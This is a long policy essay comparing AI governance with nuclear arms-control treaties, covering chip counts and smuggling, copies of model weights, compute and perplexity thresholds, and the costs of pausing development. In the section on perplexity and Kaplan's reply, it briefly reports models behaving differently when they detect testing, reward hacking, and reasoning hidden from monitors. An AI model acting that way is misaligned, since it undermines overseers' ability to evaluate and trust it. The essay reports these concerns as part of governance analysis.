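Most AI chips are not used for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's running stock at the end of 2025. Many of the other chips are used to select the posts and advertisements people see. An agreement that left those chips out would miss computing capacity that owners can quickly reassign. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. Chips used for other work resemble the empty launchers that New START included in its limit of 800, since their owner could fill them later.

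### Missing chips

Smuggled chips are the closest AI equivalent to unaccounted-for plutonium. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. The first estimate, a median of 530,000, is based on indictments and press reports of diverted chips, and allows for false allegations and undetected cases. The second, 700,000, is based on the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each one sold. The rough agreement is encouraging, although some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. Most of the uncertainty in the first estimate comes from the share of smuggling that is detected, which the researchers put at 25 percent but which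 could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, looks very much like a failed inventory. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would be three times the number in the cluster that trained the 2024-sized model described earlier. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. But instrument error can't explain a gap of 50,000 chips, so somebody should be able to account for them.

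A treaty could improve on these estimates by starting the count at the factory. New START applied to each new missile as soon as it left the production plant, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant at Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend a similar approach for AI chips. Inspectors would locate the chips at one point in time, either through declaration and inspection or at the fabrication plants, and the chips would then be tracked. They think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track, as the Megaspeed case suggests.

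### Copies of a model

Model weights have no equivalent of a missile's serial number. Consider a model with a trillion parameters (another name for weights), each stored in one byte:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10¹² bits

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 80 seconds

So a 100-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, can copy the model in about 80 seconds. The original stays in place, and because nothing is bought, no supplier has a record of the copy.

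It is unclear what would count as one model, because developers save versions throughout training, make variants for different customers, and compress models to reduce running costs. A company could declare a file and give inspectors its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents, so that they could recognise the same file later. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and a fingerprint cannot show that no other copy exists. New START's rule about misplaced missiles worked because a hidden missile is hard to move and easy to recognise if seen, whereas a hidden model looks like any other encrypted file.

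Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and monitoring the data centre closely. If the site's outgoing connections carried only 10 megabits a second in total, copying the same terabyte out would take nine days. These controls must be in place from the start, because once a copy has left or a developer has published the weights, nobody can establish how many copies exist.

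A running copy of a model, unlike a stored one, needs chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, and in practice about 16. A cluster of 16,000 H100s could run about 1,000 copies, each serving many users at once. Chips for running models are also scarce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for the tokens that models produce appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

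Negotiators could borrow START's method and attribute a fixed number of running copies to each H100-equivalent, but they would have to revise the number often. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A limit on chips still caps the number of copies running at any moment, but the cap rises as the hardware improves.

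### Warheads in storage and models at work

A warhead deters enemies even while it sits in storage, but chips and models do very little for their owners unless they are running. Chips also age. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. A state that stored a million chips as a strategic reserve would lose most of the value it paid for.

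For this reason, stockpile counts are a weaker measure of power in AI than they were in the Cold War. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), notes that earlier arms races could be measured simply by the number of battleships or missiles, though even then the number did not show whether anyone could use them well. He describes AI as mostly a business competition, "not two states stockpiling weapons", and regards revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success.

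Revenue is a sensible measure for models that companies sell, but it misses models they keep for themselves, perhaps because they think a model is too dangerous to release.

An internal-only model differs from a nuclear weapon in storage because its developer can use it to help build the next model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to seldon.report's *Anthropic, Others Warn of AI Acceleration* (2026), METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities on well-specified tasks were growing 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI-assisted research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. The 80 percent figure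 also covers all AI-assisted research, including work done with released models.

Keeping a model internal means that far fewer people can misuse it and that the developer can watch what it does. But a treaty that copied New START's distinction and treated only released models as deployed would leave out the models most likely to speed up the race. A better rule would count a model from the day its developer first uses it for work, including the developer's own research.

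### Rushing to beat the limit

Any limit that starts on a future date rewards whoever acquires the most before then. In August 1958 the United States announced that it would suspend nuclear testing from 31 October, then carried out 37 tests in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October. A ban on large training runs would encourage the same rush, with longer-lasting results, because the weights from a last-minute run would remain usable as long as someone kept the file. Storing them would be easy, since a thousand one-terabyte models fit on fifty 20-terabyte drives.

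Buyers may well have stocked up on chips before American export rules took effect, but hoarding can't be distinguished from ordinary demand in Epoch AI's sales estimates. Sales of the H800, an Nvidia chip made for China, rose from about 32,000 in the second quarter of 2023 to 57,000 in the third, then fell to 20,000 in the fourth, after the US government tightened its rules in October. But the H800 was a new product, and its 76 percent rise in the third quarter was close to the 72 percent rise for the H100 and its close relative the H200. The evidence of hoarding is weaker still for the H20, whose sales rose from roughly 325,000 to 362,000 just before the government restricted it in April 2025, because the uncertainty ranges for the two quarters overlap almost entirely.

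The incentive is still real, and rapid growth strengthens it. New START gave the parties seven years to come down to its limits, which was reasonable for forces that changed slowly. If each side's chip stock triples in a year, a cap on growth that takes effect twelve months after signing would lock in three times as many chips as the negotiators had counted. Negotiators could set the baseline at a date before the talks became public, so that later purchases brought no advantage. This would require sales records from the manufacturers, since estimates that could be off by a factor of two would lead to disputes over how many chips each side had on that date.

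### Getting rid of a stock

Under New START, a launcher counted until its owner destroyed or converted it by an agreed method. The owner could eliminate a missile silo by digging it out to a depth of eight metres, blowing it up to a depth of six metres, filling it with rubble and gravel, or using another method that it might have to demonstrate to the other side. The United States had 100 silos that had been empty since 2005 or 2008 but still counted under the old treaty because it had not destroyed them.

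No treaty has required Washington or Moscow to dismantle the warheads themselves while the other watched. When American technicians take a warhead apart, they separate the plutonium core from the explosives and usually store the core, which could be used in another weapon. A more lasting reduction is possible but slow. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into fuel for American power stations, and that fuel would have to be enriched again before it could be used in weapons.

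A company could delete a one-terabyte model in front of an inspector in a few seconds, but the inspector would learn only that one copy was gone. There is no equivalent of diluting uranium or demolishing a launcher that would eliminate any other copies, so a treaty requiring states to reduce their stored models would depend almost entirely on trust, unless the weights had never left a monitored site.

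Chips can be crushed and their serial numbers crossed off a list, but this is expensive. At the $25,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, destroying a million H100s would write off $25 billion of hardware, along with whatever the owners would have earned from it. A state that takes warheads off a missile loses no customers. Waiting for chips to age is cheaper, but today's chips stop being frontier hardware mainly because better ones replace them, so a treaty that stopped the better ones would keep the old ones useful for longer.

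Conversion may be more acceptable than destruction. New START let the United States remove its B-1 bombers from the count by altering them so that they could not carry nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar conversion for chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections but a very slow connection to the outside could still answer users' questions, but could not take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many such groups. The owner would keep most of the chips' commercial value. However, conversion is easier to reverse than destruction, and with chips, reversing it might take little more than a faster cable. Conversions also caused disputes under New START. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2019 Russia's ambassador to Washington said Moscow would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States dealt with its complaints about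 American conversion and elimination procedures. The two governments extended it anyway in 2021.

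## Setting the threshold

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The number was a compromise and didn't correspond to any physical change inside a warhead. It ruled out the largest tests, such as an American explosion of almost five megatons in Alaska in 1971, but let both sides continue developing most of the weapons they wanted. Seismometers thousands of kilometres away could also clearly record explosions near the limit.

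### Measuring 150 kilotons

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the size of its shock wave, using a formula fitted to tests of known yield:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constants a and b depend on the rock. Typical values are 3.92 and 0.81 for the Nevada test site, and 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. For a test exactly at the limit:

Nevada: 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(150) = 5.68

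Kazakhstan: 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150) = 6.08

The rock deep under Nevada is hotter than the rock under the Soviet test site and absorbs more of the shock. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would therefore estimate more than 450 kilotons and report a gross violation. The American government corrected for the difference, but many seismologists thought it corrected too little. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations.

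Even with the right constants, yield estimates in those years could be off by about a factor of two, so a reading of 150 kilotons meant a true yield between 75 and 300. A state that tested exactly at the limit would seem to break it about half the time. The two governments allowed for some of this error by agreeing that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

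The two governments had also agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have improved the formula, but only after ratification. American doubts about verification then delayed ratification, and with it the data exchange. President Ford sent the treaty to the Senate in 1976, but the Senate did not vote on it. President Carter preferred to pursue a complete test ban, and President Reagan wanted better verification first. After a joint experiment in 1988, negotiators wrote a new protocol that let each side measure explosions at the other's test site when the planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, although both governments had said since 1976 that they would respect the limit.

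The treaty suggests that a threshold needs a measurement whose errors both sides can tolerate, and that it need not mark a physical boundary. Yield also had the advantage of being stable. A kiloton was as destructive in 1990 as in 1974, so nobody had to revise the limit. But the limit on tests only partly limited weapons, because designers could test a large warhead at reduced yield. The United States put a warhead of roughly 475 kilotons into service in the late 1980s.

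### Counting operations

The usual AI counterpart to yield is training compute, which the rule of thumb introduced earlier estimates as:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

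6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should include only those. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the total would fall to 1.2 × 10²⁵, so a legal definition has to specify which parameters count.

Training compute is about as easy to measure as a nuclear explosion was in the 1980s. Suppose an inspector knows that 16,000 chips ran for 65 days and that each can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, but doesn't know how efficiently the software used them. The run used 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if efficiency was 25 percent, and 4.5 × 10²⁵ if it was 50 percent. The developer's own records would narrow the range. A developer also knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it, so it can obey a limit without building the model first.

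The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report critical safety incidents, and the largest of these developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Both laws impose duties on companies that cross the threshold but don't prohibit them from crossing it.

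The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that would use thresholds to stop development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require its approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025.

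| Training compute | Rule | Consequence above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft treaty | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft treaty | Ban |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with added duties |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | Transparency and incident reporting |

The draft's limit on clusters supports its limit on training. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would reach 10²² in 18 days, so a small laboratory could do a training run that required approval without owning enough chips to be inspected. The cluster limit also assumes that owners do not combine their chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let many clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out one large run together, and that inspectors may therefore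 need to monitor fairly small data centres.

Scher and colleagues chose such low numbers because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Their ban would have covered some well-known models that were already behind the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models but not train new ones on that scale.

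### Why the number drifts from the danger

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. Some of them had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), notes that they fall below the threshold in both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It also reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, predicted that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

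In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about the disclosure, backslashN (2026) says that McCandlish's figure includes training after the initial stage. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded that figure. The disclosure therefore shows that SB 53 misses some very capable models, but not that it misses the most capable ones.

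Better training methods are one reason. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, which is slightly less than a threefold gain in efficiency each year. At a threefold gain, training that took 10²⁶ FLOP would need this much two years later:

10²⁶ ÷ 3² = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That estimate came from models built before 2024, and the pace has probably increased. Nesov guesses that methods first available in 2026 gave about a threefold gain by themselves. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the same training would need only 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, the threshold at which the MIRI draft's ban begins.

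Even the slower rate would quickly erode that ban. At a threefold yearly gain, a developer could reproduce a model like DeepSeek-R1 with 10²⁴ FLOP about 15 months after its release. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. This rule is much more intrusive than a limit on chips, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty had no equivalent because it did not limit how much physicists could study bombs.

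Drift also occurs because a model can gain ability after training ends. A model that generates 100 times as many tokens to answer a question uses about 100 times as much computation, but its training compute doesn't change.

Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model. JOLT Digest (2026), a law and technology publication, notes that this can produce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the FLOP. A student with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is below the EU threshold and 5 percent of the total for the trillion-parameter model above. A treaty could count the teacher's training computation toward the student's total. This would be simple if one company owned both models, but much harder if the student's developer had collected the outputs from a rival's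 public service.

A threshold can also cover too many models. LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects that regulators will eventually become confident that some models above a threshold do not deserve special attention. A fixed number could then burden harmless large models while missing dangerous small ones. Better verification cannot solve this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that even if inspectors could confirm that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, someone would still have to show that the number addresses the danger.

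### Testing what a model can do

The obvious alternative is to base the threshold on capability. Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for American developers that start at 10²⁵ FLOP and apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. But it adds that a capability threshold may make sense over time, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

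A test score is useful as a threshold only while scores can still rise. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam introduced in 2020, was once a standard test of general knowledge. Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. If treaty drafters in 2020 had chosen 95 percent as a sign of dangerous ability, no model could have legitimately reached the threshold.

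Epoch AI's capabilities index postpones this problem by combining many tests on a single scale that newer, harder tests can extend. An index is good for tracking general progress, but it can hide a specific danger. Two models with the same score might differ greatly in their knowledge of virology.

A more basic difficulty is that developers can test a model only once it exists, whereas a bomb designer can predict the yield fairly well before a test. Even after a model has been tested, users may still be finding better ways to prompt it months later. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A treaty that relied entirely on capability tests would therefore need rules for models found to exceed the threshold after they had been built.

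### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure somewhere between counting operations and testing finished models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for agreed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

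Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average. If a model gives the four correct tokens in a short passage probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼:

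loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 4 = 1.04

perplexity = e^1.04 = 2.8

A perplexity of 2.8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of ½ would have a perplexity of 2. Because better models have lower perplexity, a perplexity limit sets the minimum value a model is allowed to reach.

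OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on a private sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. 机器之心 gives 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November.

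These figures have been changing quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The internal model's successors would need about 17 months to get from 0.732 to 0.70 at the old rate, but only two and a half months at the new one, which is much less time than negotiators usually take to reach an agreement.

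Perplexity has advantages over a compute limit. Unlike a compute count, it reflects the improvement when a better algorithm produces a better predictor from the same number of operations. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training, and it does not max out as quickly as an exam. The main drawback is that nobody knows what a given score implies. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an informed guess about where large changes will come, and the dangerous level could be above or below it.

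Comparing companies is also difficult because scores depend on the test text and on how a model's software divides text into tokens. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but each company used its own data, so the numbers aren't comparable. This seems fixable, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test. The test text would have to stay secret, because a developer that trained on it would get a misleading score.

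### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives Anthropic's own loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks successfully. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch AI index:

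| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit set in 2023, slightly below GPT-4's score, would thus have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

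Kaplan also argues that companies could worsen their models' perplexity with almost no harm to their business, because customers pay for a model's answers and never see its pretraining loss. In the four-token example, if the developer made the model give the correct last token a probability of 0.0001 instead of ¼, perplexity would jump from 2.8 to 20. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company might have good technical reasons to change its training objective or its tokens, and auditors might not be able to tell whether this was cheating. Lowering a capability score would hurt the company more, because it would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

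Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score by any means. He cites an automated audit of four recent Claude models. 机器之心 reports that misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence because there are only four models, and the largest also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being watched. Kaplan describes the result as preliminary. He also concedes OpenAI's opposite worry, that better pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

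The objection about reinforcement learning is the best supported of the three. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the frontier of open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity cap would at most cut progress to about half its current speed, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. But these models were released when there was no cap. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would put more money and people into everything else, so progress under a cap might well be faster than Ivanov's estimate.

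Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal because half speed would still be a substantial slowdown, although they prefer other ways of pacing AI. They worry that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They also warn of an overhang, in which companies keep discovering better training methods that the cap stops them from using. If someone lifted or broke the cap, capabilities could rise quickly towards where they would have been without it.

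Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination is harder to game than a single number, but it is also harder to put in a treaty, because rival governments would have to agree on what to do when one measure crossed its threshold and the others did not.

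### Choosing a number and changing it

Negotiators could avoid much of this difficulty by using each measure for a different purpose. Training compute is known in advance and fairly easy to check, so it suits a low threshold that determines which projects inspectors examine. Perplexity could show during training that a model was becoming stronger than its compute suggested. The results of capability tests could then determine whether the developer may continue or release the model. A threshold that triggers a ban must be set much more carefully, but a compute threshold for inspections could be several times too low without disaster, because a harmless model would only be inspected.

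Any compute threshold must also allow for the time until someone can revise it. Suppose negotiators believe that training with current methods becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP, that efficiency triples each year, and that measurements could be off by a factor of two. The limit that remains safe until the next review is:

review after one year: 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 2) = 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

review after two years: 10²⁶ ÷ (3² × 2) = 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

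If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the two-year limit would have to be 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the level at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. The efficiency rate affects the limit far more than the measurement error does. The starting figure of 10²⁶ is the least certain, and no calculation can replace evidence about what models at that scale can do. More frequent reviews would let negotiators accept a higher limit, so frequent reviews should appeal to companies as well as to people worried about safety.

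Diplomats can't renegotiate a treaty every year, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to enter into force. A better precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists controlled chemicals in an annex that members can change without ratifying a new treaty. Members used this procedure in November 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents, less than two years after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. That was quick for diplomacy, but at a threefold yearly gain, an AI threshold would have lost more than four-fifths of its force in that time. Scher and colleagues allow their thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect, and would require only a small number of governments to approve a change.

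LawAI warns that provisions for revising thresholds tend to disappear during drafting unless someone champions them, and that they were largely missing from the final version of SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill. Drafters could instead make the threshold fall automatically, for example by a factor of three each year, unless the parties agreed to hold or raise it. The limit would then tighten if the parties deadlocked, whereas a fixed threshold would in effect loosen as training became more efficient. Companies would object that the threshold could fall faster than efficiency improved and forbid useful models. The strength of that objection depends on how much those models are worth.

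Lowering the compute limit would not remove models trained legally under the old one, and developers could use those models to produce training data for smaller ones that met the new limit. The rules would have to state whether older models could stay in service and whether anyone could train new models on their outputs. They would also need a procedure for a developer that stayed within the limit but found that its model had an unexpectedly dangerous ability. The test-ban negotiators could excuse an occasional slight breach because an explosion that was a little too large ended immediately. An AI model still exists after the mistake, so the developer should at least have to stop using it and secure the weights until inspectors have tested it.

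## Weighing the cost of stopping when AI is useful below the threshold

A state that agrees never to build a nuclear weapon gives up little besides the weapon, but a company that agrees to stop developing AI beyond a certain level gives up its next model, which would probably have earned more than the last one. Horowitz and Kahn call the bomb's value binary and AI's continuous. Even the oldest and crudest bomb changes a state's position in the world, whereas the value of AI, like that of aircraft carriers, combustion engines or electricity, depends on how well it performs.

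Part of the reason is physical. A nuclear explosion needs enough fissile material, packed closely enough, for the neutrons from each splitting atom to split others. Below this critical mass, the reaction dies out. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that weak early bombs were basically impossible, although its author is unsure how much weaker the first bombs could have been. The US Army fielded a warhead with a yield of about 20 tons of TNT in the early 1960s, but by then designers had been building bombs for more than fifteen years.

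The claim that the value of nuclear weapons is "binary" is more convincing for the step from no bomb to one, which the NPT tries to prevent, than for whole arsenals, where the word is too strong. If the first bomb had delivered all the value, the superpowers would not have built tens of thousands more.

Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might also have a binary effect if it gave whoever built it first a lasting advantage. They call the concept ambiguous and unproven, and add that AI short of superintelligence still has strategic value. But AI's value could rise smoothly for years and then change abruptly at some level, which is mainly what people who want a cap on AI fear.

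In early 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky answered listeners' questions on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, and gave an analogy for AI that he said he sometimes used. He asked them to imagine nuclear weapons that are made from a billion pounds of laundry detergent and "spit out gold until you make one that's too large". That one ignites the atmosphere and kills everyone. In the analogy, nobody can calculate how large is too large, and the private laboratories collecting the gold don't want to hear about the danger. Yudkowsky was contrasting AI with real nuclear weapons, where nobody could profit from setting off a few and everyone knew how a full nuclear war would end.

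The image of a burning atmosphere comes from the Manhattan Project, where physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a bomb could start a fusion reaction among the nitrogen nuclei in the air. They calculated that the heated air would lose energy too quickly for the reaction to spread. AI developers have no comparable theory for working out which training run would be too large. The image illustrates why people might keep going despite a danger, but it isn't evidence that training runs become fatal at some size.

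### What AI earns now

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic reported about $17 billion, though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, fourteen times the figure for the first half of 2025.

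Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that this was $10 billion more than a month earlier, and that 11,900 customers were each paying over $100,000 a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, and the company was nearly 20 percent below its own projections for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

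These figures are revenue, not profit. Anthropic's filing with its half-year revenue also lists a loss of $80.7 billion, which Franzen says needs explaining. Anthropic still raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, and its market value exceeded $2 trillion for part of the first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

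Anthropic has also committed itself to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, well above its annual sales at the October rate. A treaty that froze AI at its present level might not reduce current sales, but it would threaten the growth Anthropic needs to meet these commitments. A government with an unfinished bomb has no customers or shareholders who would lose from a freeze.

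### A worked example of when to stop

An example with invented numbers shows how such earnings affect the decision to stop. Suppose that AI capability rises in steps, and that the dangerous level is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15. Each step earns the developer 10. Crossing the dangerous level causes the world losses of 1,000, of which the developer bears 50. For now, the developer's earnings are the world's only gain.

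The developer has reached level 5 safely and is deciding whether to go on to level 6:

chance that the next step crosses = 1 ÷ (15 − current level) = 1 ÷ 10 = 10%

world's expected loss = 10% × 1,000 = 100

developer's expected loss = 10% × 50 = 5

The developer expects to earn 10 and lose 5, so it goes ahead. The world earns the same 10 and expects to lose 100. If nothing goes wrong, the developer faces the same choice at level 6, but with a smaller range left in which the dangerous level could lie:

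| Current level | Chance that the next step crosses | World's expected loss | Developer's expected loss | Chance of having crossed by this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 100 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 6 | 11% | 111 | 5.6 | 10% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 125 | 6.3 | 20% |
| 8 | 14% | 143 | 7.1 | 30% |
| 9 | 17% | 167 | 8.3 | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 200 | 10.0 | 50% |

The developer stops at level 10, where the expected loss from another step equals the gain. But a developer that follows this plan has a 50 percent chance of crossing the dangerous level before reaching level 10, even though no step it takes looks bad by its own calculations.

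A disaster may end the climb early, so the developer takes an average of four steps beyond level 5. It expects to earn 40 from them and lose 25 (half of 50), a net gain of 15. The world's expected gain is also 40, but its expected loss is 500.

Those 15 are also a modest reward for the developer, less than a quarter of the 65 it could expect in total. It had already earned 50 on the way to level 5, at no risk, and if it stopped there it could go on selling what it had built. By contrast, if a bomb programme yields nothing until the last step and then yields 100, a government that stops one step short has spent the money and gained almost nothing.

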